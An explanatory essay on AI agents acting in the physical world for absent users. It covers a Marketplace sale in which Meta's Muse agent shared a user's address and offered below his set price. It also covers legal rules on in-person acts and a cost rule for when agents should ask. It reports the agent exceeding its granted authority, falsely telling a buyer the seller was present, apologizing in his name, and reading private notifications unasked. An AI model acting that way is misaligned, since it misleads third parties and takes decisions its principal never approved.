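# AI Agents Acting in the Physical World for a Person Who Is Not Present

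## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for someone who is not there?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes steps towards a goal by itself. In 2026 several large technology companies began offering such agents to the general public for everyday errands, such as selling a used item, comparing dinner orders or asking a shop for a refund. The person names the errand and does something else while the agent works. Some errands have physical results, as when a courier sets out or a stranger comes to the door. People have always had friends, relatives and paid representatives act for them in their absence, and laws and customs have developed around that practice. Using software instead raises the questions of when the person still has to be present, which decisions they can leave to the agent, and who is responsible for the outcome.

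### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he left the bargaining to Muse, an AI agent that Meta had launched that month. Within a day, a buyer he did not know was standing outside his home at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, given him Robb's home address and, when he arrived, sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. The Associated Press reported the story in October, and the Los Angeles Times ran it as *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*.

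NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives a more detailed timeline, based on screenshots that Robb posted. The asking price was 15 Canadian dollars. The buyer wrote that he would come between 8 and 10 pm, reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. The automatic reply went out at 9:27. He waited another eleven minutes, left upset and gave Robb a negative rating. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026) recounts that Muse then apologized to him in Robb's name and only afterwards informed Robb.

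Robb at first objected that he had never agreed to any of it. Then he went through the logs with Meta's staff and found that he had overlooked a choice he made while setting Muse up. He could allow it to message buyers once or always, and he had chosen "always allow". From then on Muse could send messages from a template, which according to SMARTmania contained the pickup address Robb had typed in. He had thought that the agent would still check with him before it shared his address or accepted an offer. Meta said that its review had found no breach of the applicable privacy rules. By Robb's account, the company also promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

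Muse made a second error, which drew less attention. It apparently indicated that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item he was selling. Meta acknowledged this mistake to the Associated Press and did not comment further. Robb and Meta could interpret the "always allow" permission differently in the keyboard sale, but this second error is arguably more serious in principle because no interpretation of that permission allows an agent to go below a numerical minimum its user has set.

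The case rests on Robb's account, his screenshots and Meta's partial confirmation. NDTV Profit points out that none of this independently explains why the agent decided as it did. A single sale also can't show how often such things happen. The buyer later came back and bought something else from Robb, who has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Robb told the Associated Press that the outcome could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

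### Agent, principal, delegation, authority

A standard chatbot answers when someone prompts it. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop: it takes a step, observes the result and chooses the next step, and it can go on doing so while the user looks elsewhere. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, write such a system as

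S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model and H the "harness", meaning the software around the model that holds its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and approval steps. E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the person or institution that delegates authority to it. For the keyboard sale, M is Muse Spark, the model on which Muse runs according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The message template and the "always allow" setting belong to H. E is Marketplace and, through it, the street outside Robb's building. U is Robb. The breakdown is useful because it shows that a cleverer model might not have prevented the visit. The address left Robb's account through a template and a setting, and both lie outside the model.

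The **principal** is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, here Robb. In law an agent must be a person, so Muse's legal position differs from that of a friend whom Robb might have asked to sell the keyboard, and this difference matters for liability. The buyer was not a principal. Zhu and Cai put such people in a separate category because they bear the consequences of a system that they neither operate nor authorised. The buyer could not reliably tell from the chat which messages came from Robb and which from software, and Robb later suggested that Meta label the automatic ones "Sent By Muse".

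**Delegation** means handing over a task along with the authority to decide how to do it. Robb handed the bargaining over to Muse, which meant letting it make decisions. If he had dictated each message and used Muse only to type it, he would have delegated nothing important.

**Authority** is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, as distinct from what the agent is able to do. The keyboard sale went wrong because the two differed. Robb allowed Muse to send messages, but on Marketplace a message can accept an offer, give out an address, or claim that the seller is at home. His permission didn't limit what the messages said, though he cared about their content. Zhu and Cai warn that the more general an interface is, the less safe it is to conclude that an agent may do something because it technically can. They also distinguish an agent's memory from the persistence of its authority,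 meaning credentials or permissions that outlast the occasion on which someone granted them. One example is the "Always allow" permission, which Robb gave during setup, before this buyer had made any offer.

A **physical-world decision** is a choice that moves people, goods, money for goods, or devices, with effects outside the computer. Writing the keyboard's description would not count, but accepting the offer and sending the address did, because together they brought the buyer to Robb's door. These decisions are harder to undo than decisions that affect only the computer. A user can restore a deleted draft, but an apology does not give the buyer his evening back, and he still knows where Robb lives.

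### Four routes from software to the physical world

In everyday life, an agent most commonly acts in the physical world by sending **a message or an order that gets other people to do something**. This requires only an account. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes how a dot, the agent that OpenAI launched in September 2026, can browse delivery services, fill a cart at each of several restaurants, and send the user a comparison with estimated tax and tip. The user picks one. Once the order is placed, a cook and a courier do the physical work, and neither needs to know that software prepared the order.

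**Connected devices** take commands directly. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a limited preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which agents can find a programmable device, read its state and send it instructions. The agent reads short descriptions, in ordinary language, of what the device is and which safety limits it enforces. The demonstrations involved laboratory equipment such as microscopes and machines that dispense liquids. Zhu and Cai note that these demonstrations came from Anthropic and its partner laboratories, with no independent testing. A home thermostat or electronic door lock is simpler but works the same way, performing a physical action when it receives a command over a network.

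**Robots and vehicles**, such as household robots and driverless taxis, also take commands, but they have to perceive a changing space and move through it. RT-2, a model for controlling robots, was trained on images and text from the web and recordings of robot movements. It turns a camera image and a sentence into motor actions. Across 6,000 evaluation trials, its developers found that it handled unfamiliar objects and instructions better than earlier systems. Zhu and Cai add that a model of this type may only convert the current instruction into a short run of movements. Another part of the system may choose the task and decide when to stop, so a report of a capable robot should make clear which part the researchers tested.

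The last and least familiar route is for an agent to **hire a person**. On RentAHuman, an online marketplace built for this purpose, an agent can search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect the evidence that the job is done and release the payment from escrow, according to the site's documentation. Zhu and Cai cite a February 2026 preprint whose researchers examined 303 tasks on the site and traced 99 of them, about a third, to channels that software uses to post. They found tasks involving credential fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance and attempts to get round identity checks. The study covered one site at one moment, so little can be inferred from it about hired errands in general. But it does show a weakness in any safeguard that restricts only the agent's own computer, since an agent that cannot enter a building can pay a person to do so.

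The routes differ in where a safeguard can be placed. The maker of a lock, a heater or a robot arm can build in a limit that applies whatever command the device receives, and Zhu and Cai call for emergency stops that work independently of the model. A message to a stranger has no such limit. The buyer outside Robb's building had only false information on his phone to go by.

### Degrees of presence

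Someone who is "not there" may be following a sale on a phone from another city, or may not know that a sale is under way. We can distinguish six degrees of absence, using the keyboard sale as the example.

| Degree of presence | What it would look like | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | Robb meets the buyer at the door | Anything, up to the handover |
| Watching remotely | Robb reads the chat live from elsewhere | Whatever he notices and can stop in time |
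| Reachable | Robb is out, and his phone rings when an offer comes in | Whatever the agent asks him about |
| Approved the final act | Robb agreed to this buyer, price and hour, then switched off his phone | Nothing more, but he chose this deal |
| Approved only limits | Robb set a lowest price and the hours for pickup | Nothing about this deal, only the range it had to fall within |
| Unaware | Robb learns of the deal after the buyer has come | The aftermath |

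This order is rough, because a person can approve an action in advance without being reachable when the agent acts, or be reachable without having approved anything. A passenger on a long flight may have approved a purchase in full detail but be impossible to reach when the shop offers a substitute. Someone sitting by the phone may have approved nothing. Neither is present in the strict sense of being on the spot, where a person can see the buyer's face or notice that the keyboard has a broken key. Approval of limits can also vary in formality, from a remark in a chat to a signed mandate with an expiry date.

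A higher place in the table does not guarantee better control. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details, and that someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In a point that closely fits Robb's evening, they add that if an agent turns to the person only after doing something irreversible, it is notifying them, and they have no control left.

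Robb's place on the scale depends on the act. He had approved very loose limits for messages in general, but he was unaware of this buyer, this price and this hour, which puts him at the bottom. He believed he was two rows higher, in the middle of the scale, at approval of the final act, because he expected Muse to ask him before any deal. Muse evidently had a way to reach him, since it wrote to him later the same night, but it did not contact him when it mattered. The buyer had read that Robb was on the spot, which is the top of the scale.

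### The agents on sale in late 2026

Muse arrived in the United States in September 2026, free for most uses, with subscriptions for heavier use. Meta says that it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and Meta advertises it for tasks such as selling a car for more money. It reports back when there is news, and Meta promises that it will ask the user before sensitive steps, "like sending an email or making a purchase". The wording of that promise matters in light of Robb's experience, because his case involved a chat message and a sale, under a permission that he had made permanent. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs beside Muse and must clear whatever it sends to the internet. Meta also promises a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and notes that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions".

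OpenAI launched its dots on 29 September, describing them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI at first offered them only on its more expensive plans and held most of them back in Europe. In December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including those in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. In a household example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

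OpenAI sets firmer limits than Meta on what an agent may do when the user has asked for nothing. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot may then read connected sources and save private notes. The tools it uses for this cannot directly message other people, change content in connected apps or control a browser, and no user setting lifts that restriction. Once the user has assigned a task, the dot can operate its own browser, and the user's "Custom Rules" apply. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) explains that these rules sort actions into those the dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may not take. In the table's terms, a dot can only read when the user is unaware, and the user chooses which row applies to everything else.

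Digital Trends lists Grok Bots, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as rivals. Robb has been trying Grok Bots since he disconnected Muse. These accounts of unattended work all come from the makers or from journalists describing new products, so they establish what the companies intend. There is already a dispute about whether agents stay within their permissions. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without being given access. A Meta spokesman replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in" and requires users to switch on two separate settings. Aten says he granted neither permission. On 2 October Apple announced new controls for the Mac, citing agents that access mail, messages and browsing history without users' full knowledge.

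## Which acts must a person do in person, and why?

Most errands that people give to AI agents are ones they could already have given to a friend. American agency law, the rules on acting for another person, lets people do through a representative nearly anything they could lawfully do themselves. The exception is acts "so peculiarly personal that their performance cannot be delegated". That wording comes from the Florida Attorney General's *AGO 78-89*, a 1978 official opinion about a daughter who wanted to register her mother to vote.

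### The daughter's question

The supervisor of elections in Manatee County asked whether a daughter could sign her mother's voter registration form under a power of attorney, a document in which one person authorises another to act in their name. The mother was 89, bedridden, and unable to sign or make a mark instead. The supervisor wrote that she did not have all her mental faculties, but no court had declared her incompetent.

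The Attorney General's office first found that the mother was eligible. Florida's constitution disqualified only people with a felony conviction or a court finding of mental incompetence, so her condition made no difference. But the office concluded that her daughter could not sign for her. Florida required applicants to take an oath and to swear in writing either that they had never registered elsewhere or that they had asked for any earlier registration to be cancelled. Courts and legal reference works broadly agreed that voting and registering were too personal to delegate unless a statute allowed it. Florida had no such statute, and a registration counted only if it was made the way the law required. The mother therefore kept her right to vote but, on the facts in the letter, had no obvious way to use it.

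The office contrasted this with a 1968 Texas case about a statute that let certain relatives register a family member. In Florida, people had to register themselves. In a later opinion, on a tax exemption for homeowners, the Florida Attorney General added a second exception to the general rule, for acts that a statute requires people to perform personally. Legislatures can therefore decide whether an act may be delegated, and Florida's did so for some acts in a 2011 law on powers of attorney. According to *Power of Attorney New Act* (2011), on the lawyer's blog The Frampton Files, that law bars a representative from voting in a public election, swearing an affidavit about what the principal personally knows, or performing a contract that calls for the principal's own services.

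### Wills, marriages, oaths and notarised signatures

As of June 2026, a will in England and Wales still had to be a physical document, signed and witnessed, despite a proposal to allow electronic wills (Patterson, *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, 2026). The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) explains that a will that breaks the formal requirements is invalid even when everybody knows what the dead person wanted. The property then goes to the people named in an earlier valid will or, if there is none, to those who inherit under the default rules. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws for American states to adopt, describes the traditional American rule in *Why Your State Should Adopt the Uniform Electronic Wills Act* (2021). That rule requires a tangible document signed by the person making the will and by two witnesses.

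A testator can still delegate much of the work. A lawyer can draft the text. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Wills Act* (2019), a testator can dictate the will to speech-recognition software, as long as the words have become readable text before the signing. Another person may sign in the testator's name, but only at the testator's direction and in the testator's physical presence. As an exception, a court in England can make a will for someone who lacks the mental capacity to make one.

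Marriage rules vary more. In Montana both parties sign the application, and at least one of them normally appears before the court clerk. Under the Montana Legislature's *Solemnization and registration* (2011), someone who cannot attend the ceremony may authorise a stand-in, or proxy, in writing. According to LegalFix's *Section 40-1-301*, the person conducting the wedding must be satisfied that the absent party cannot come and has consented. If not, the couple can ask a court for an order. Since 2007 one of the two has had to be a Montana resident or a member of the US armed forces on active duty. California, Colorado and Texas also allow proxies, according to KMON's *It's Only Legal in Four States and Montana Is One of Them*, but at least one of the couple must be in the state.

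The law may require both the person swearing an oath and the official who hears it to be present. That official is usually a notary public, who also verifies signatures on important documents. The commentary to the Uniform Electronic Wills Act explains that a notary must be physically present to administer an oath unless the state has a statute on remote notarisation. Florida has such a statute, so the notary can be in another city, but the state's power of attorney act still bars a representative from swearing to what the principal knows.

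### What being there achieves

In "Consideration and Form" (1941), an article about contracts, the American legal theorist Lon Fuller gave the classic account of why the law insists on formalities. In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, he separates objections to the content of a promise from objections to how it was made, such as that it may be hard to prove later or may have been made on impulse. A ceremony, such as putting the promise under seal, removes both of these objections without changing the promise's content.

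Hirsch (2014), in *Formalizing Gratuitous and Contractual Transfers*, sets out the three functions that Fuller found in legal forms. The evidentiary function is to provide reliable proof of what people agreed. The cautionary function is to make them think twice, since a ceremony shows them that the step is serious. The channelling function is to give a simple outward test of whether they meant to be legally bound, and by what kind of arrangement. In a passage quoted in CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, Fuller compared channelling to speech. Just as a speaker has to put a thought into words that others recognise, someone planning a legal transaction has to choose a recognised form, such as a lease or a sealed contract.

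In the same year, Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson, who studied wills, identified a protective function that Fuller had left out. Witnesses make it harder to bully or deceive the person making a transaction. Gulliver and Tilson thought this protection mattered only for the dying, because anyone else who briefly gave in to pressure could later contest the transfer or revoke the will.

Many formalities work at a distance. A signed letter sent by post is evidence, and filling in a printed form expresses an intention in a standard way. Being present adds, first, proof of **identity**. Witnesses who watch someone sign know who signed, whereas a signature on an emailed document could come from anyone with access to the account.

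Presence also gives others a chance to notice whether the person has mental capacity and is free from pressure. This protective function works less well than the ceremony suggests. The Law Commission says that undue influence often happens in private and often comes from someone close to the testator. It may be impossible to prove after the testator's death. The American drafters concede that a witness who merely watches someone sign, whether in the room or by video, may not have enough contact to judge that person's state of mind.

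The effort of attending in person creates a **pause**, because someone who has to find two witnesses and agree on a time has a chance to reconsider. The witnesses can also **testify** afterwards. The drafters give this as one reason for requiring them, since witnesses are identifiable people who can answer questions about whether the testator acted voluntarily and made sense. The act's model affidavit addresses many of the same questions. In it, the testator swears to be an adult of sound mind who is signing willingly and under no undue influence, and the witnesses swear that this is true to the best of their knowledge.

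In everyday decisions, acting in person has two further functions that theorists of form had less reason to discuss. One is **seeing what the record leaves out**. A listing for a flat has photographs, a floor plan and a price, but a visitor also notices the smell of damp and the bar downstairs. An agent that compares a hundred listings has more information than the visitor about rents in the area, but it has only what landlords chose to upload. A live video tour helps if the person watching knows what to ask for, though much of the value of a visit comes from noticing things one did not think to ask about.

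Being present also lets a person **stop the act**. Fuller's cautionary function works before a decision, but a person on the spot can also change course while others are carrying it out, for instance by telling the removers to put the piano down. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act has a rule that closely fits this function. Witnesses may attend by video if the state agrees, but someone who signs for the testator, or destroys a will on the testator's instructions, must be in the same physical place as the testator. The drafters do not explain this difference. One plausible reason is that a testator in the room can see what the helper is doing and object before it is finished. The statute therefore requires physical presence in the situation most like an AI agent's, where someone else performs the act in the principal's name.

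Formalities also have drawbacks. Hirsch reports the view of another scholar, Mark Glover, that they are a barrier to making a will because they make it slower and more tedious. Fuller wrote that "forms must be reserved for relatively important transactions", and most purchases are not that important. A spoken agreement is often enough to make a contract, so a few chat messages could settle the price of Matt Robb's keyboard. This is also why the payer's consent at checkout has developed its own safeguards. Hirsch would prefer formalities to depend on the circumstances of a transfer, such as whether it takes effect at once or years later, rather than on whether lawyers classify it as a gift, a will or a contract. His proposal suits errands well because a sale can involve anything from a used keyboard to the family home.

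### Where lawmakers let people stay away

If presence matters for these reasons, a rule that waives it should serve the same purposes in another way. The rules for remote notarisation, electronic wills and proxy marriage do this to varying degrees.

In **remote online notarisation**, the signer appears before the notary by live audio and video. The document can be on paper or digital, depending on the state. Because the notary cannot inspect the signer in person, the procedure includes extra steps to establish identity, and it protects the document against tampering. These measures serve the evidentiary function of meeting in person quite fully, and arguably better than a hurried look at a driving licence. They protect less well against pressure, because the notary can see and hear the signer but not anyone behind the camera. The signer can still hesitate, ask a question or stop the signing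 by ending the call.

**Electronic wills** can involve two changes that are easy to confuse. A screen replaces paper, and a video link replaces the shared room (*An Update on Electronic Wills Statutes*, ACTEC Foundation podcast, about 2019). A 2013 Ohio case involved only the first. Javier Castro dictated his will to his brother, who wrote it on a tablet with a stylus. Castro and two witnesses then signed on the same tablet in the same room, which preserved every function of presence. The court accepted the document as a written will.

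At the time of the podcast, states disagreed about the second change. Nevada and Florida allowed remote witnesses, while Arizona and Indiana required them to be in the room. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act leaves the choice to each state. It defines "electronic presence" as people in different places communicating in real time to the same extent as if they were together. A will signed this way can be valid with no extra steps, but to make it "self-proving" the testator must use remote online notarisation, which gives stronger proof of identity. Sworn statements made at the signing of a self-proving will spare the witnesses from having to confirm their signatures later. The drafters judged that remote witnessing should not create significant new evidence problems, but they gave no figures to support this.

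Acting online weakens the pause for thought more than it weakens the other safeguards. In one of the drafters' examples, a man called Alejandro revokes his will by logging in to the website that stores it, pressing a button and confirming his choice in a pop-up window. This takes seconds and is legally sufficient. The pop-up gives him a brief chance to reconsider, much like the approval requests that AI agents use. The drafters still consider making a new will the more reliable way to revoke an old one.

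Some American states let a judge excuse missing formalities under a rule called harmless error. In a Michigan case, a 21-year-old man left instructions about his property in an unwitnessed note on his phone shortly before his death. The courts upheld the note as his will because the evidence of his intention was clear and convincing, as the rule requires. The judge's inquiry serves the evidentiary function of the formalities, but it comes too late to give the testator time to reflect or to protect him from pressure. In the Oregon Law Commission's *Questions on Uniform Electronic Wills* (2025), members of a working group asked whether the rule would undermine the safeguards for remote signing. They also feared that someone could forge a will in a word processor and find two people to swear that they had seen it signed. False witnesses can support a forged paper will too, but a typed name leaves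 no handwriting to compare.

English reformers have drawn the lines differently. The Law Commission would accept electronic wills only if a "reliable system" keeps them secure, according to Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*. Patterson reads the commission's analysis as excluding a typed name or a pasted image of a signature, and he notes that it does not regard storage on a home computer as adequate proof of which file is the will. The American drafters accept either kind of signature if the testator meant it as one. The English proposal is less strict about presence, because it would let a person who signs on the testator's behalf attend by video, which the American act forbids. Both bodies wanted to protect testators from fraud and pressure, so agreement on the purposes of presence evidently does not settle how strong a substitute has to be. The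 English proposal is also untested. Westminster Brief's *Modernising Wills* (2026) records that in June 2026 the responsible minister told the House of Commons the government was still considering the report.

**Marriage by proxy** goes furthest in allowing absence, because the absent person does not take part even by video. Montana is the only state that lets both partners be absent, with a stand-in for each, according to KTVH's *Double-proxy marriages are on the rise in Montana*. KMON reports an average cost of $700 and an unsourced estimate of more than 4,000 such marriages in a single year. The written authorisation provides evidence, and the paperwork gives the couple some time to think. The protective function depends heavily on the person conducting the wedding, who must be satisfied that the absent party consents but has no guidance in the statute on how to check.

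| What presence provides | Remote notarisation | Electronic will, remote witnesses | Marriage by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Extra identity checks | Witnesses on live video, plus remote notarisation if the will is to be self-proving | Signed application and written authorisation |
| Signs of incapacity or pressure | What the notary can see and hear | What two witnesses can see and hear | The judgment of the person conducting the wedding, or a court |
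| A pause | Arranging the call | Arranging the call | Preparing the documents |
| Later testimony | The notary and a tamper-protected document | The witnesses and any affidavits | The officiant and the documents |
| Seeing what the record leaves out | Only what the camera shows | Only what the camera shows | Nothing, for the absent party |
| Stopping the act | The signer ends the call | The testator ends the call | The absent party must reach the proxy in time |

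In a proxy marriage, both parties have signed an application to marry each other, and the proxy only stands in for the absent party at the ceremony. On the scale of presence described earlier, the absent party has approved the final act. The proxy has no authority to decide anything, so the arrangement is not delegation. Proxy marriage is therefore a poor precedent for an AI agent that chooses among offers, but a better one for an agent that carries out a single transaction its principal has already approved in full.

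### Acts that only the person can perform

Suppose a substitute for presence could make everyone certain who the principal was and that he or she was lucid, under no pressure and free to stop the act at any moment. There would then be no reason to require the principal to attend for most acts, such as the sale of a house or voter registration apart from its oath. But some acts would still lack something if another person performed them.

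Testimony is the clearest example of an act that a person must do in person. If a woman saw a car accident, her brother can deliver her written account, but he cannot swear to it as a witness because he did not see the accident. He could swear only to what she told him. Better identity checks would not help, because nobody doubts who he is. The bar on affidavits in Florida's power of attorney act reflects this limit, which would also apply to software that had read all her messages.

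Voters must cast their own votes because the choice has to be theirs. A representative free to choose would have two votes, one in his own name and one in the principal's. But the voter doesn't have to be in any particular place. Someone who fills in a postal ballot at the kitchen table still does the voting, just as someone who consents to a marriage in writing from a military base still does the consenting. As communication improves, people can do more of these personal acts from a distance.

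Custom also expects people to do some things themselves that no statute mentions, such as apologizing. People ordinarily take an apology to mean that the sender knows what went wrong and regrets it, but when Muse sent an apology to the keyboard buyer in Robb's name, Robb did not yet know about the problem. An assistant can help word an apology, a letter of condolence or a wedding vow, but the recipient cares whether the person giving it means it.

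A sceptic can reply that this whole class of acts is mere convention. Texas allowed relatives to do what Florida called too personal to delegate, and Montana allows weddings with neither spouse present. For centuries, a wax seal made a promise binding because everyone understood the ritual. Melvin Eisenberg's 1982 article, excerpted by CALI, describes how a printed device or the initials "L.S." replaced the wax, though few people noticed or understood them, and how about two-thirds of American states changed the old rule. Morris Cohen wrote in a 1933 work on contracts that many of our own customs would look to an outsider like irrational rituals kept up from habit. On this view, people who insist on voting or apologising themselves may simply be attached to what they know.

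The objection is strong against some requirements to attend in person. Montana's experience suggests that people can consent to a marriage without standing at the altar. The objection fails for testimony, because no change of custom can give the brother a memory of the accident. Voting falls between these two cases. A legislature could let representatives choose for other people, but that would change how many choices each citizen makes, not only the ceremony.

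A practice can be conventional and still be useful. Cohen thought that handshakes and signatures meet a human need for sharp distinctions because they mark when talk becomes commitment. The Law Commission, after the first comprehensive review of English wills legislation in almost 200 years, found that many of the old rules still served sound purposes. The seal lost its purpose once people stopped understanding it, and apologies could lose theirs if everyone came to assume that software writes them. People do not assume this now, so someone who receives an agent's apology in another person's name is likely to be misled about who is sorry. This is a practical argument for the "Sent By Muse" label that Robb proposed.

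## Which decisions can safely be left to an agent?

The law would let someone else do most errands, since they involve no oath, vote or personal memory, but not all of them are safe to leave to software. An agent that reorders dishwasher tablets and one that unlocks the front door for a courier may run on the same model and make mistakes equally often. But a mistake with the door could do far more harm than a mistaken tablet order, which costs a few dollars. Researchers have therefore tried to work out which features of a task make it suitable for delegation, and when an agent should stop and ask.

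### Properties of a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had large online markets of agents in mind, but their list also applies to a household, where five of the characteristics matter most.

**Criticality** is how important the task is and how bad a failure would be. Buying the wrong brand of bin bags is a nuisance, but buying the wrong strength of a child's medicine could put the child in hospital.

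**Uncertainty** can concern the request, the surroundings or the chance of success. "Buy the same coffee as last month" leaves little doubt about what to buy, but an agent told to "buy something nice for Dad" has to choose almost everything itself. Even when the request is clear, the agent may not know whether the parcel shop closes at noon.

**Verifiability** is how easily someone can check the result. A milk delivery can be checked by counting the cartons, but few people can tell whether an electrician has wired a socket safely. Tomašev and colleagues would split a task like the wiring until each part has a result that someone can check. For example, the agent might collect quotes from three licensed electricians and leave the choice to the householder and the inspection to a professional.

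**Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects of a decision. A shopper can empty an online cart for nothing and return an unopened lamp for the price of postage, but nobody can put back a felled tree. Some decisions can be undone only for a limited time. For example, a customer can often cancel a dinner order until the kitchen starts cooking.

**Subjectivity** is how much a task's success depends on taste. Choosing a shade of green that suits the bedroom is subjective, unlike checking whether a light bulb fits the lamp. For subjective tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to specify what they value and give feedback over several rounds.

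The other six are complexity, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints (such as a landlord's ban on drilling) and contextuality, which is how much background information the agent needs and how sensitive that information is. Contextuality is easy to overlook at home. An agent that orders lunch for someone with a kidney disease has to know about the disease, so the errand exposes medical information even if the agent orders the right lunch.

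Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, they would grant access for one task at a time, often with a person's approval. They also note that some tasks are so short, certain and unimportant that elaborate checking would take more effort than the task justifies. This is a design proposal, and they don't explain how to weigh these properties against one another.

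A household list should also include the **effect on other people**. A robot mower that starts at six on a Sunday morning can wake the neighbours even if it doesn't bother its owner. An act can also be reversible for the principal but irreversible for someone else. A customer who cancels a haircut can book another, but the hairdresser has lost the hour.

The other is whether a choice **expresses who someone is**. Stefano Valente (2026) calls this "identity valence" in *The Interposition Problem*, a personal contribution to a European Commission discussion forum. He proposes a "non-delegable core" of acts that are both irreversible and important to a person's identity, such as ending a significant relationship, making an irreversible medical decision or entering a binding contract. He would forbid agents to carry these out autonomously even if the user agreed.

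This ban seems too broad, since people have long let human representatives sign contracts for them, and even buying a sandwich forms a binding contract. But Valente is right that money is a poor measure of how much some choices matter. A novel for a friend's birthday costs $15 and the friend can exchange it, yet the friend may care a lot about who picked it.

### A rule for when to ask

A task's properties can conflict, as when it is irreversible but urgent. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a method for weighing them. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz illustrated his principles with LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened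 the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let P be the probability that the user wants the service. Acting brings a gain, a, if the user wants it and does harm, b, if the user does not. Both are measured against doing nothing. Acting is then better than doing nothing when

P × a > (1 − P) × b, or equivalently P > b / (a + b)

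If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when the probability that the person wants the action is above 75%. The program can also ask, which is usually better than taking an unwanted action but usually worse than doing the right thing immediately. There are then two thresholds, and the program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. The one for acting is higher when the person is deep in other work, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and lower when the person is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come.

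An AI agent with an errand already knows that its principal wants something done. Its doubt is about whether it has chosen correctly. For that situation Horvitz's approach reduces to a simpler rule, which does not appear in his paper. The agent should ask when

q × p × L × (1 − r) > c

- p is the chance that the agent's choice is wrong.
- L is the loss if it is wrong.
- r is the share of the loss that the principal can undo.
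- q is the chance that asking catches the error.
- c is the cost of asking, including any delay.

The rule comes from comparing two average losses. If the agent acts at once, the average loss from its errors is p × L × (1 − r). If it asks, the principal loses c to the interruption and still suffers the errors that asking fails to catch, so the average loss is c + (1 − q) × p × L × (1 − r). Asking is better when it prevents more loss, on average, than the interruption causes.

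### Three errands

The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works. None of them is a measurement.

| Errand | p | L | r | q | c | q × p × L × (1 − r) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder detergent | 0.05 | $15 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $0.50 | $0.06 | Act |
| Give a buyer the home address | 0.05 | $2,000 | 0 | 0.8 | $0.50 | $80 | Ask |
| Call a plumber to a leak | 0.1 | $400 | 0 | 0.8 | $300 | $32 | Act |

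If the agent chooses the wrong detergent, the person might get the wrong scent, and the shop accepts most such returns. Asking the person first prevents an average loss of six cents but takes fifty cents' worth of their attention.

Asking before sharing an address is worth 160 times the effort it takes, because a stranger who has read the address can't be made to forget it and the harm could be large. The agent is no more likely to be wrong about the address than about the detergent, and asking about it takes no more effort. Matt Robb, whose agent gave his address to a keyboard buyer, expected it to ask him first.

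The leak example shows that an agent may be right to act alone, even when its act is expensive and irreversible, if the principal can't answer quickly. The agent might waste $400 by calling out a plumber for a puddle that came from a spilled bucket. But if the principal is on a plane, water could do $300 of damage before an answer arrives. If the principal picks up the phone at once, the agent should ask first. The delay then does almost no harm, so c falls to perhaps $5, which is less than the $32 benefit of asking.

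The agent may also be able to take a smaller step first. Horvitz advised designers to prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when the software is unsure. In a house with a connected water valve, the agent could close the valve and then ask about the plumber, because shutting off the water is easy to reverse and reduces the harm from waiting.

### When the agent does not know its own error rate

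An agent can often apply the rule with only a rough idea of p. Rearranging the formula gives the error rate at which asking starts to pay:

p = c / (q × L × (1 − r))

The agent should order the detergent unless it gets such orders wrong more than 42% of the time. For the plumber the limit is 94%. For the address it is about 0.03%, or one error in 3,200 disclosures, and it would be rash to assume that an agent is that reliable. In all three cases the decision stays the same over a wide range of error rates.

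The estimate matters more in intermediate cases. Suppose a shop has run out of the dessert for a dinner party and the agent must choose a substitute. If a bad choice causes a loss of $40 (an invented figure) that can't be undone, q is 0.8 and asking costs $1, the break-even error rate is about 3%. An agent that chooses badly 1% of the time should go ahead and one that does so 5% of the time should ask, but few users could say which of the two they have.

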